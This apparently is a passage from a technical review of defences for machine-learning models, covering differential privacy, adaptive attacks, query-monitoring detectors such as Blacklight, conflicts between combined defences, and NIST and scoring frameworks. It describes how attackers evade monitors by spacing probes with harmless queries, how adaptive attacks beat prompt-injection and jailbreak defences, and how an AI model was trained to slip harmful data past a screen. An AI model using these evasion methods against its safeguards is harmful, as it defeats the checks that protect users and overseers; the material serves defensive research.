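In differential privacy, ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Both letters have different meanings in adversarial training.

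Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data. If δ is zero, no attack on the model can make them more than 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, or more than 73% sure when ε is 1. When ε is 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee means little by itself, although real attacks usually fall far short of the limit. A hospital should therefore ask which ε a supplier used, not just whether the model is "differentially private". It should also ask what counts as one record, because if a patient has 20 records and the guarantee covers each separately, the effective ε for that patient can be 20 times as large.

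At every step, the standard training method calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, adds the changes together, and then adds random noise. Shrinking the changes limits each record's influence, and the noise hides whether a particular record took part. The noise also hides some of what the model should have learned. This effect is usually worst for small datasets and rare cases, because there are fewer examples to outweigh the noise, so a hospital studying a rare disease is affected on both counts.

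In 2022, De and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 94.78% for the undefended model in the earlier table. That is a large drop in accuracy for a fairly weak guarantee, although developers can reduce the drop by starting from a model pretrained on public data.

In return, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and it still holds if somebody steals the weights. But it doesn't protect a secret that appears in many people's records.

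### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

Most adversarial training and data filtering comes with no such proof. The evidence for these defences is that they have stopped the attacks tried so far, which is weak evidence if those attacks were weak.

Many evasion attacks use the gradient to find the small change to an input that raises the model's loss fastest. Some defences make the gradient vanish or fill it with random noise. Standard attacks then fail without a usable gradient, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can find them, for instance by working out the changes on a similar model without the defence. Researchers therefore test each defence with adaptive attacks, which they design specifically to defeat it.

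Defensive distillation, an early defence, shows how misleading a weaker test can be. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) repeats the developers' result that the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The survey also reports that it shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which suggests that it mainly made harmful inputs harder to find. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated it with attacks adapted to the defence. The 2020 RobustBench ranking includes four other published defences that scored below 2%, one of which scored zero.

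To avoid such results, Croce and colleagues accept only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. They also welcome adaptive attacks that lower a model's score.

Adaptive attacks have also beaten defences for language models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and against attempts to get models to break their rules. Adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though most had originally let through almost no attacks. The October 2026 work on training data was also an adaptive test, in which Balcells Obeso and colleagues let an AI model practise against a screen similar to one that Anthropic uses. With enough attempts, the model got harmful data through. Anthropic has other defences too, and the researchers ran the test to find gaps before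 an attacker does.

A team considering a defence should ask whether the defence's developers tested it this way. If the team runs its own test, it should tell the testers how the defence works and record how many attempts and how much time and money they needed. A result such as "the attack succeeded after 40,000 queries" is more useful for choosing a defence than "the attack succeeded".

### Noticing attackers while they probe

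Eykholt and colleagues, of IBM Research and Stony Brook University, think this style of testing has gone too far. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has the whole model or can query it undetected and without limit. Under that assumption, a defence has to be nearly perfect and has to be part of the model. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. In practice, they argue, a model is one part of a larger system, and an attacker usually has to investigate it before fooling it, so defenders should watch for signs of that investigation.

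They compare this kind of monitoring to a login page, which locks an account after a few failed attempts because a password can't survive unlimited guesses. A company can protect its model in the same way, because an attacker searching for a successful change typically sends many nearly identical inputs in quick succession. The monitoring system only has to detect that series, without working out whether any one input would fool the model.

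Four case studies from MITRE ATLAS describe attacks outside the laboratory, some of them exercises by security researchers. In three, attackers could query the model freely, and in the fourth a badly configured server had exposed material that would let an attacker obtain the model. A study of a working phishing detector found that the few people trying to evade it used blurring, cropping or misspelling instead of published attacks. This suggests simple defences may stop many real attackers, though we can't estimate how many from a study of one detector.

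One experiment used two versions of a small image model trained on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other with adversarial training. Both were attacked with PGD, which uses the model's gradients, and with Square Attack, which uses only its outputs. Each attack was run on 100 images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Without monitoring, all the attacks eventually succeeded. PGD needed an average of about 7 queries against the normal model and 21 against the adversarially trained one, while Square Attack needed 63 and 72.

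They then added detectors that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alert when a new query was too similar to any of them. One detector, Blacklight, turns each input into a set of short codes that are similar for similar inputs, so it can compare queries quickly. To succeed, the attacker had to fool the model before triggering an alert.

| Training | Attack | Successes out of 100 without a detector | Successes out of 100 with Blacklight |
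|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | PGD | 100 | 41 |
| Adversarial | PGD | 100 | 7 |
| Normal | Square Attack | 100 | 24 |
| Adversarial | Square Attack | 100 | 13 |

Monitoring helped in every case, and most when the model was also robust. Adversarial training forces the attacker to send more queries, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack. The experiment therefore supports using both defences more than it supports replacing one with the other.

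The researchers also tried a simple adaptive attack, in which the attacker sent harmless queries between the probes. PGD's success rate against the robust model with Blacklight then rose from 7% to as much as 25%, and they report that it succeeded almost every time once the probes were far enough apart. They argue that the defender still gains, because the attacker needs many more queries and has to guess how long the detector's memory is. That argument is fair if queries cost money or accounts are hard to get, but much weaker for a free service that anyone can use.

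In its developers' tests, Blacklight raised no false alarms on 10,000 small pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. But those collections contained separate items, while many real systems receive similar inputs all day. The border service's camera may send nearly identical pictures of the same sky every second, and a mail server may receive thousands of copies of one newsletter. Both teams would have to measure false alarms on their own traffic before letting a detector block anyone.

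The PGD part of the experiment is also artificial. An attacker who can calculate the model's gradients usually has a copy of the model and can run the whole search on it, sending the monitored system only the final query. The Square Attack results better show what monitoring can do against an attacker without a copy.

### When query limits and human review are enough

Query limits and monitoring work best when the attacker has to learn about the model by using it and every attempt is risky. For example, a hospital might use a model to detect staff who look at patient records without a good reason. Staff cannot submit test cases and see the model's answers, and an employee who experiments with real records risks an investigation after the first few attempts. Tight access, logs and human follow-up may give enough protection here without adversarial training. Eykholt and colleagues cite work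 on stealthier attacks that still needed a few hundred queries of the kind that set off alarms, which would be far too many in the hospital's case.

Showing a model's scores to outsiders also helps attackers. Proofpoint, an email security company, used to attach its model's scores to the headers of emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, collected the scores, trained an imitation of the model and used that to design messages that got through. Removing the scores from the headers would have been an easy way to make this harder.

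Limits are less reliable against this kind of copying than against probing. An attacker can build an imitation by sending ordinary emails that are quite different from one another, so a detector that looks for similar queries will miss them. The team can still limit each account's daily queries, but if an imitation needs 50,000 answers and each account gets 1,000 a day, an attacker with 50 accounts can finish in a day. Eykholt and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a substitute this way and attack it offline, and they offer no solution.

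Query limits do not help when the attacker has a copy of the model. The developer may have published the weights, installed the model on customers' phones, or lost it in a break-in. In one of the ATLAS cases, fraudsters in China beat a face recognition check that ran in a phone app. They used a modified phone to feed it artificial images directly, apparently with no limit on the number of tries, and then issued fake tax invoices. A team in this position should assume that the attacker can keep testing attacks on the copy until one works. Adversarial training still makes a working attack harder to find, and differential privacy still protects the training records.

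Human review can work even then, because an evasion attack usually leaves the input looking normal to a person. If the attacker has made faint changes to a picture of an aeroplane, the guard still sees an aeroplane. But the picture may never reach the guard, because teams often send people only the cases where the model is unsure, and a successful attack can make the model confidently wrong. Random checks will probably miss it too. If the border service takes 10,000 pictures a day and its staff can look at 200, a single altered picture has a 2% chance of being among them.

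The service would do better to choose pictures for human review using a signal the attacker has not manipulated, such as radar. If the radar shows an object and the model detects nothing, a person should look at the picture. For a spam filter, the signal might be a user's complaint or a sudden burst of mail from a new sender.

Human review also works only if it happens before the harm. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for an hour while somebody checks it, but a self-driving car has to respond to a road sign immediately. Review doesn't help much against membership inference either, because the attacker's queries can look exactly like a customer's. So developers will probably have to accept the drawbacks of a model-level defence where attackers can get hold of the model and a single wrong answer is dangerous, or where the training data are sensitive and many people can query the model.

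## What happens when several defences are combined

A hospital that puts a diagnostic model in a phone app may want the model to resist altered images, keep patients' records private and carry a hidden mark that identifies stolen copies. Researchers have published defences for each purpose but usually test them one at a time. If two defences change the same data or weights, one can undo the effect of the other.

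If one defence stops 80% of attacks and another stops half of the rest, together they should stop 90%, but only if neither makes the other less effective. This is most likely when they act on different parts of the system. In the Blacklight experiment, for example, query monitoring did not change the model, so it could not weaken the adversarial training.

### Defences that run together and defences that work together

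In May 2026, researchers at Purdue University published *Landseer*, a system for testing combinations of defences. They distinguish two requirements for a combination. Structural composability means that the tools can run one after another, because each produces output the next can use. Qualitative composability means that running them together does not significantly weaken any of the defences or the model.

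Tools often fail the structural test for mundane reasons. One outlier-detection program, which looks for training examples unlike the rest, only labelled each example 0 or 1, but the next tool needed a dataset as input. The researchers had to add a step that deleted the examples labelled 1.

Qualitative problems are harder to notice, because the pipeline still runs to the end and produces a model. The researchers use the word "interference" when one tool changes another's results, for better or worse, and they name three types:

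- Pairwise interference: two tools perform differently together than they do alone.
- Ordering interference: the result depends on which tool runs first.
- Global interference: a tool affects the others' results whenever it is part of the combination.

### Testing 700 combinations

The researchers began with 35 published defences, including some for fairness and for explaining a model's answers. Eleven had no public code, four worked only on tables of data, not images, and six had bugs that nobody could fix. The researchers replicated the results of the other 14, in some cases after updating old packages, and added 11 of them to the system. A team that picks a defence from a research paper should therefore check that the code exists and runs before planning around it.

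They then tested about 700 combinations on CIFAR-10, the set of small images used in the RobustBench ranking, with ResNet-20, an image model with only about 270,000 weights. They classed a change of less than 2% in any measure as negligible, 2% to 5% as moderate and more than 5% as severe.

Earlier studies had examined 15 of the pairs, and *Landseer* reports conflicts in eight of those 15. In the table below, fingerprinting means recognising a stolen model by behaviour it already has, rather than by a mark added to it.

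| Conflicting pair | Earlier studies |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training and a watermark (hidden mark) in the training data | Agree |
| Adversarial training and backdoor removal after training | Agree |
| Watermark in the training data and backdoor removal after training | Agree |
| Adversarial training and differential privacy at deployment | Agree |
| Differentially private training and a robustness defence added afterwards | Agree |
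| Adversarial training and fingerprinting | Disagree with one another |
| Adversarial training and explanation tools | Found no conflict |
| Differentially private training and fingerprinting | Found no conflict |

The paper's text reports that it confirms earlier results for 13 pairs, but its breakdown into eight conflicts and seven compatible pairs adds up to 15. In its table, six conflicts and seven compatible pairs agree with at least one earlier study, which makes 13. The other two conflicts are in the last two rows above.

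Five of the seven compatible pairs include a fingerprinting or explanation tool, which only examines the finished model. The other two combine differential privacy with a defence against poisoning. This combination makes sense because differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including poisoned ones.

The conflict between adversarial training and differential privacy matters most for the hospital. According to one of the earlier studies, adversarial training changes the model in a way that makes membership inference easier. If the hospital protects its app against altered images this way, it could reveal more about who was in the training data.

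However, the Purdue researchers set ε for differential privacy at 50, which is so high that the mathematical guarantee is practically worthless. At that setting they added little noise, so the defences that were compatible with differential privacy in this test might conflict with it at an ε of 1, where the noise would be much greater.

Whether a defence helps can depend on when it is applied. Adversarial training conflicted with backdoor removal after training, but combining it with outlier removal before training improved both defences by more than 5%. A team worried about both poisoning and evasion might therefore do better to clean its data before training than to repair the model afterwards.

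Order can matter within a stage too. With no other defences, outlier removal and watermarking worked equally well in either order. But when adversarial training or backdoor removal was added, it was better to remove outliers before watermarking, possibly because filtering after watermarking discards some of the marked images.

Defences that acted before or during training affected other defences, for better or worse, in more than 95% of combinations. Some results for larger combinations are hard to explain. For example, adding fingerprinting to five other defences raised robustness by more than 5%, even though fingerprinting doesn't change the model. The researchers give no range across repeated runs, so the increase may be due to chance.

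### How a defence can erase a watermark

An owner can watermark a model by planting a backdoor through its training data, for example by using a small white patch on 10% of the images as the trigger. If the owner later suspects that a competitor has stolen the model, they can send the competitor's model some patched images and check whether it gives the label they chose.

The Purdue researchers made their watermark with the method from the 2017 backdoor demonstration. Adversarial training penalises a model when a small change to an image changes the model's answer, but the watermark relies on a small patch doing exactly that. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from unusual examples, which include the patched images.

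Tools for removing backdoors can also remove a watermark that the model's owner planted as a backdoor. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) tested this with pruning, which removes the weights that seem to serve a backdoor. Before pruning, the watermark worked on more than 99% of images carrying the trigger patch, both in a dataset of clothing pictures and in one of faces. Afterwards, it worked on 71% of the patched clothing pictures and none of the patched faces.

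An earlier study, *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022), tested several ways of proving ownership alongside adversarial training and differential privacy. Both defences weakened watermarks of this kind. Adversarial training also suppressed another type of mark, designed to show that somebody had trained on a particular dataset, but differential privacy left it intact. Duddu and colleagues explain that the images carrying this mark were so similar to ordinary ones that the noise added by differential privacy did not suppress them.

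The owner can avoid the conflict by putting the watermark in the answers that the model sends to users instead. One method changes about 0.2% of these answers, and a competitor who trains a copy on them also copies the mark. Duddu and colleagues combined this method with adversarial training, and both kept their full effect. But the mark is only in the answers, so it does not help against someone who steals the model's weights.

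### Predicting a conflict before training

Testing every combination takes a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues therefore propose predicting conflicts with up to four questions about a pair of defences:

1. Do both act at the same stage (before, during or after training)? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Does the defence applied later change the whole model or dataset? If so, expect a conflict. If not, the pair should be compatible.
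3. Does the defence applied earlier rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, the pair should be compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, expect a conflict. If not, the pair should be compatible.

The method correctly predicts a conflict when a watermark is followed by adversarial training. The two defences act at different stages, and the watermark relies on a backdoor, which adversarial training suppresses.

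The method for predicting whether two defences are compatible gave the right answer for seven of eight pairs from earlier studies, but the researchers had used earlier studies to design it. The 30 new pairs they then tried on the clothing and face pictures are a fairer test, and the method was right about 27 of them. A simpler rule, that defences are compatible if they act at different stages, was right about only 16, according to the paper's breakdown (its text says 18).

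The method recognised all 22 compatible pairs, but it called three of the eight conflicting pairs compatible. This kind of mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, because a team that relied on the method could install two conflicting defences and wrongly believe that both were working. Adjusting the settings removed one of these three conflicts.

One conflict it missed, which *Landseer* also found, was between adversarial training and pruning. The table shows the effect of pruning a model after adversarial training.

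| Dataset | Measure | Adversarial training only | With pruning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Accuracy on altered images | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| Clothing | Accuracy on ordinary images | 86.9% | 90.4% |
| Faces | Accuracy on altered images | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Faces | Accuracy on ordinary images | 73.4% | 80.3% |

Pruning restored accuracy on ordinary images to about the level of an undefended model but removed much or all of the robustness. A team that checked only ordinary accuracy would think pruning had improved the model. The researchers suspect that the same weights store what the model learned from poisoned images and from adversarial training, so removing one removes the other. None of the settings they tried solved the problem.

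Studies can also disagree because they measure different things. Szyller and Asokan found adversarial training compatible with fingerprinting, but according to *Landseer* they reported only whether the fingerprint still worked, not whether the model was still robust. They also used a different version of adversarial training. Duddu and colleagues counted adversarial training as compatible with explanation tools, although the error in the explanations rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on the clothing pictures. The error fell on the faces. These mixed results make the conflict in *Landseer* less surprising than the two studies' opposite verdicts suggest.

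Combining defences can still work. Duddu and colleagues also tried a few sets of three defences. In one set, adversarial training, an explanation tool and a watermark in the answers all remained useful. They built these sets from pairs that had already worked together, so the results show that three defences can work together, but not how often they do.

### Retraining automatically after an attack

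Two studies from 2026 ran model-level defences as steps in an MLOps pipeline. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built on Kubeflow, an open source platform for training and running models on a cluster of computers. The pipeline trains a small model to read handwritten digits and stores its accuracy. While the model is in use, a program continuously measures its accuracy on incoming images. If accuracy falls by more than 5%, the pipeline automatically retrains the model with adversarial training.

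The attacker in this study is an insider who copies the model from shared storage and uses it to calculate altered images. The table gives results for the weakest and strongest attacks. Retraining used changes of the same size as those in the attack.

| Accuracy | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model on altered images | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Retrained model on the same images | 94.6% | 89.4% |
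| Retrained model on images altered to fool it | 92.4% | 83.3% |
| Retrained model on ordinary images | 99.2% | 98.8% |

The recovery is large, but the test was easy because the attack calculates each image in a single step, while the retraining used a stronger attack with 20 steps. The researchers did not test the retrained model against the 20-step attack or an adaptive one. The defence also worked less well when the retraining used smaller changes than the attacker did, and a real team would not know the attacker's limit in advance.

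The trigger may be harder to use in practice because measuring accuracy requires the right answers, and a mail company does not know which incoming emails are spam until users complain or staff check them. By then the altered emails have already got through. An attacker might also set off retraining to waste the company's computing budget. Bouras and colleagues do not report how long retraining took or what it cost.

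An ordinary pipeline control might have been a cheaper defence against this attacker. Without read access to the shared storage, the insider could not have copied the model, though they could still have attacked it through queries.

### Several defences in a pedestrian detector

Zhang and colleagues tried a harder task, finding pedestrians in street photographs. They trained their system on 2,975 images from German cities and added defences at three stages. Before training, they cut patches from some images and pasted them into others, to dilute any poisoned examples. During training, they used adversarial training and stopped when results on a separate set of images no longer improved. After training, they used distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

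The figures below are miss rates, the share of pedestrians that the system failed to detect, averaged over several false-alarm rates. They cover pedestrians who were mostly visible and more than 50 pixels tall. The poisoning attack had a 10% chance of moving each label to the wrong place. FGSM and DeepFool are two ways of calculating altered images.

| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
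|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped against every attack, and most against combined ones. But when there was no attack, the system missed about 15% more pedestrians than it did without the defences. Whether that is acceptable in a car depends on how likely an attack is, because the extra misses happen in everyday driving.

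The defences also increased the average time to process an image from 39 to 47 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre chip. Checking inputs added 5 to 8 milliseconds per image, and security monitoring used another 2.3 GB of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time. Storing the model's weights with fewer bits reduced the slowdown to 8% and kept 94% of the robustness.

Stronger adversarial training was not always better. In a separate comparison, the undefended model settled after 290 passes through the data, with a miss rate of 11.3%. Moderate adversarial training raised these figures to 320 passes and 16.35%, and doubling the size of the adversarial changes used in training raised them to 450 passes and 23.65%.

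The full set of defences usually did best. When the attacker poisoned 15% of the data, for example, the full set had a miss rate of about 22%, compared with 30% when only the defences used during training were applied. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the training defences alone did as well as the full set or better. In those cases, the steps before and after training added work without adding protection.

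### What the pipeline contributes

Neither study compares the same defences with and without an MLOps pipeline. Running the same adversarial training by hand, with the same data and settings, should have produced an equally robust model. Zhang and colleagues also recommend pipeline controls such as access limits, signatures and audit logs, but their attack experiments test only the training techniques. Their results therefore support model-level defences and show that a pipeline can deliver them.

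A pipeline can still make these defences more dependable. A robust model may lose its robustness when the team retrains it, and someone running the steps by hand might forget one or change their order. As with the border service, the defences can work without MLOps but are harder to maintain.

The approval gate is particularly useful when a team combines defences. Testing each defence separately would not have caught the pruning problem, because adversarial training and pruning each worked alone. The gate needs to test the finished model against every attack that its defences are meant to stop. For the spam filter, this could mean testing every new version with reworded spam, backdoor checks and membership inference attacks, then rejecting any version that does much worse than the last.

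### From small image models to large language models

Most of this evidence comes from small image models. The largest language model in the poisoning experiments described earlier has nearly 50,000 times as many weights as ResNet-20. The newest of the 35 defences in *Landseer* dates from 2023, and Duddu and colleagues say they do not cover defences specific to language models. Zhang and colleagues discuss language models but did not test any. They also warn that their settings for pedestrian detection could be counterproductive elsewhere.

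Duddu and colleagues found that, in small image models, a watermark in the training data and another in the model's answers worked together on pictures of clothing but conflicted on faces until the researchers changed the settings. Since changing the pictures can reverse a result, it may not hold for a language model with billions of weights. A larger model might have room to learn both a watermark and robust behaviour, or its defences might interfere in ways that don't occur in small models.

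Conflicts with a clear cause are more likely to carry over to other models than the measured percentages are. Suppose a company watermarks its language model by training it to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase, so that it can recognise stolen copies, and later trains the model to remove hidden triggers. The company should expect the watermark to weaken, because the later training targets the behaviour that the watermark relies on. It would have to measure on its own model how much the watermark weakens.

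A developer of a large model cannot afford to train 700 versions. The developer can use the four questions to rule out some bad combinations cheaply, and smaller versions of the model to help narrow the choice further. But the questions did not reveal three of eight conflicts even on small image models, so the developer still has to test the full-sized model with all its defences in place.

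## How to choose and rank defences for a particular system

Testing combinations shows a team which defences can work together on its model. Which to pay for first depends on what attackers could do to the system, what those attacks would cost, and how much of that cost each defence would prevent. Official guidance is more helpful for listing the options than for ranking them.

### From attacks to controls

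NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI and explains its approach in an annotated outline for a January workshop (NIST, 2026). The first overlay covers predictive AI, such as models that classify things or forecast events.

NIST starts by matching the attacks in its taxonomy with controls that counter them. It then identifies the controls in its "moderate" baseline for ordinary computer systems, which it assumes the organisation already has. Finally, it adapts the controls to two example uses of AI, covering the training, deployment and maintenance of the model. In one example, a company uses sensor data to predict when its machines will need repair. In the other, a company screens job applicants by their CVs and updates the model after interviews and hires.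 The second company is more exposed to poisoning and evasion, because anyone can send it a CV.

One of the controls, AC-06 (least privilege), is in the moderate baseline, so NIST assumes the organisation already limits what its staff can access. NIST leaves the control's wording unchanged and adds guidance for AI. Under this guidance, organisations should consider giving the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the monitoring software separate identities, and should limit each to particular datasets, artefacts and computers. NIST marks the control "continuous" because it applies at every stage, and expects the permissions to change between stages.

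For the hiring model, the training pipeline's account might be allowed to read past applications and save a new model, but not to release it. After deployment, the service that scores CVs would be able to read the approved model but none of the training data. During maintenance, the retraining account would also be able to read interview results. An attacker who took over the scoring service through a malicious CV could then copy the model, but could not use the service's account to alter the training data.

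The outline works through 11 controls in this way, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It lists 48 more for possible inclusion, among them provenance, input checks, differential privacy and automatic voltage control. NIST plans to list the chosen controls in the catalogue's alphabetical order, from access control to supply-chain controls, so a team with money for only three would have to rank them itself.

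The baseline assumption implies that ordinary security comes first, but NIST gives no evidence that this order prevents the most harm. It has asked reviewers to suggest alternatives to the assumption and plans to revisit it. The assumption may be wrong for a particular organisation, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed, so a team should check that its baseline controls work before using an overlay to add more.

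NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, but it seems to be behind schedule. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. The update left the outline unchanged but renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

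### Why NIST may stop ranking outcomes

NIST proposes priorities in a separate document, the December 2025 preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft gives each of the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework a priority for each of three aims: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. An outcome is a result that an organisation should achieve, such as understanding which services it depends on.

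| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Most critical; address immediately if resources allow |
| 2 | Moderate | Address after the high priorities |
| 3 | Foundational | Generally important, but may be less urgent |

The draft's last level is called "Foundational". People who call MLOps a foundational defence usually mean that it should come first, so they could easily misread the draft. Megas and colleagues add that "foundational" does not mean low priority, which makes the label even harder to interpret.

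An outcome's priority also depends on the aim. For example, understanding which services the organisation depends on is level 1 for securing AI systems, level 2 for using AI in defence and level 3 for resisting attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective, based on expert knowledge and observations in the field, and tell organisations to adjust it to their circumstances.

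NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found the levels unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public meeting on 28 April, proposes four options:

1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for activities to complete first, like prerequisites.
3. Replace the levels with a measure of how much AI changes ordinary security practice.
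4. Remove the priorities altogether.

NIST prefers the last option. It points out that priorities differ between, say, a hospital and a shop, and that AI is changing so quickly that a ranking could soon be out of date. A ranking could also lead managers to refuse a security team's request for money for something critical to their organisation, because NIST has put it on the lowest level.

The agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) included time to discuss the proposed priorities, so the document shows what NIST wanted before the meeting, not its final decision. NIST planned to release the next full draft in 2026, but the draft does not seem to have appeared by early December.

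Even without priorities, the Profile can save a team some work by marking the outcomes for which AI adds nothing to ordinary security practice. For example, NIST considers encrypting a model's weights no different from encrypting other stored data. A company that already encrypts its files can extend that control to model weights with little extra work, and spend more time on problems its existing security programme does not cover.

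ETSI's "shall" and "should" only show which provisions are compulsory, so they don't rank defences either. Tracking assets and withstanding adversarial attacks are both "shall" provisions, so the standard doesn't determine which to fund first. Being able to restore a known good state is a "should", yet it might be the most urgent of the three for a model that retrains every night on data from the public. The eight-country guidance leaves such choices to each organisation's risk assessment.

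### Scoring vulnerabilities with CORTEX

Researchers have proposed ways to put numbers on such an assessment. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. They gave each group a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents it contained, and an impact (I) on the same scale. They combine the two with a curve:

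U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I)

The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and a value of 0.12 reproduces their published scores. The final score adds five features of the system:

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the setting, G the level of regulation, T technical exposure, E public exposure and R the risk that remains after safeguards. Each runs from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the scores for a public, general-purpose AI assistant.

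| Vulnerability | Incidents | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 31 | 4 | 5 | 0.756 |
| Supply chain or pre-trained model | 15 | 2 | 5 | 0.682 |
| Adversarial inputs (evasion) | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0.653 |
| Model extraction | 12 | 2 | 3 | 0.617 |
| Abuse of feedback loops | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.438 |

Poisoning and supply-chain attacks score higher than evasion, but this may overstate the case for pipeline controls because the likelihoods come from public incident reports, which probably undercount evasion. If a company that runs a spam filter raised the likelihood of evasion from 2 to 5, evasion would score 0.756, the same as poisoning.

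The five features of the system do not affect the order of the vulnerabilities. They are the same for every vulnerability in the table, so together they add 0.438 to each score. Abuse of feedback loops therefore scores 0.438 despite a likelihood of zero, while the highest score for any of the 29 groups is 0.770. The features could help a company decide which of its systems needs attention first, but not how to rank the threats to one system.

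The curve flattens towards the top, although Muhammad and colleagues intend it to give extra weight to the most serious risks. Raising likelihood times impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.158 to the final score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.014. To tell its worst risks apart, a team would do better to compare the original products of likelihood and impact.

Defences barely affect the score either. For a general-purpose system, the suggested range for remaining risk (R) is 0.4 to 0.7, so even the best safeguards lower the score by at most 0.045 through that term. The formula also leaves out the cost of defences. A team can use CORTEX as a checklist of vulnerabilities, but not to choose which defences to buy.

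### Scoring controls against known attack techniques

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) starts from the controls. An assessor looks for evidence of each control, such as a configuration file, and scores the control from 0 to 3. For query limits, a score of 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour.

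The researchers link these scores to attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS. For each technique, they divide the mitigations into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which add further protection. For model extraction through an API, access control and query limits would be core and monitoring would be optional. A technique gets the highest feasibility score, 3, if any core mitigation is missing. It gets 0 only if every core mitigation is at full strength and every optional one scores at least 2. The weakest core mitigation determines the result, so a strong control elsewhere cannot make up for it.

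They assessed five open source projects against 54 techniques, using 15 controls that leave evidence in a public code repository. They then recalculated the results as if eight of those controls were at full strength. Most of the eight protect the pipeline or help with recovery, including pinned package versions, vulnerability scanning, bills of materials, published hashes and rollback. They left the other seven, including access control and API query limits, unchanged.

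The total in the table below is the sum of feasibility times impact for all 54 techniques. The researchers set every impact to 2, so the worst possible total is 324.

| Project | Total before | Total after | Techniques at feasibility 3 before | Techniques at feasibility 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
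| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

The total fell by 7% to 18% for every project, but each still had at least 19 techniques at the highest feasibility. A team that looked only at the total might keep improving its pipeline controls while the system remained exposed to an attack with no core defence.

However, the researchers calculated these results from their own rules and did not test them by attacking the projects. Under a stricter rule, which requires every control linked to a mitigation to be strong, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the changes. Huang and colleagues also checked by computer that their rules are consistent, for example that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible, but this check does not show that the scores match what attackers can do.

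They then implemented two of the improvements in their own copies of KServe and vLLM by adding an automatic bill of materials and a security scan of the code. In each project, the feasibility of one technique out of 54 fell from 1 to 0. That is a small change for two widely recommended controls, though it doesn't measure how many attacks they would prevent.

The scores also depend on the assessor. Two assessors working from the same evidence gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one level in 11. In the remaining case, vulnerability scanning in KServe, one gave a score of 0 and the other a 2.

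The choice of controls matters too. KServe had the best total of the five, but the 15 controls don't include checking models before serving them, and Kliukovkin found that KServe serves models from ordinary cloud storage without this check.

Huang and colleagues deliberately leave out how often attackers try each technique and how attackers respond to new defences. Their method is therefore good for finding missing controls and showing an auditor what has changed, but a team deciding which gap to close first also needs to estimate losses and costs.

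### An invented example: a fraud classifier

Suppose a payments company fine-tunes a public model to detect fraudulent payments. It retrains the model every week on customers' reports of fraud the model missed and genuine payments it blocked. The company, threats and figures in this example are invented.

The team estimates the expected loss, or average yearly loss, from each threat. It thinks there is a 10% chance each year that someone will tamper with the model, its code or its packages, and that this would cost 2,000,000. The expected loss is 10% of 2,000,000, or 200,000 a year.

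| Threat | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Tampering with artefacts | 200,000 |
| Poisoned customer feedback | 50,000 |
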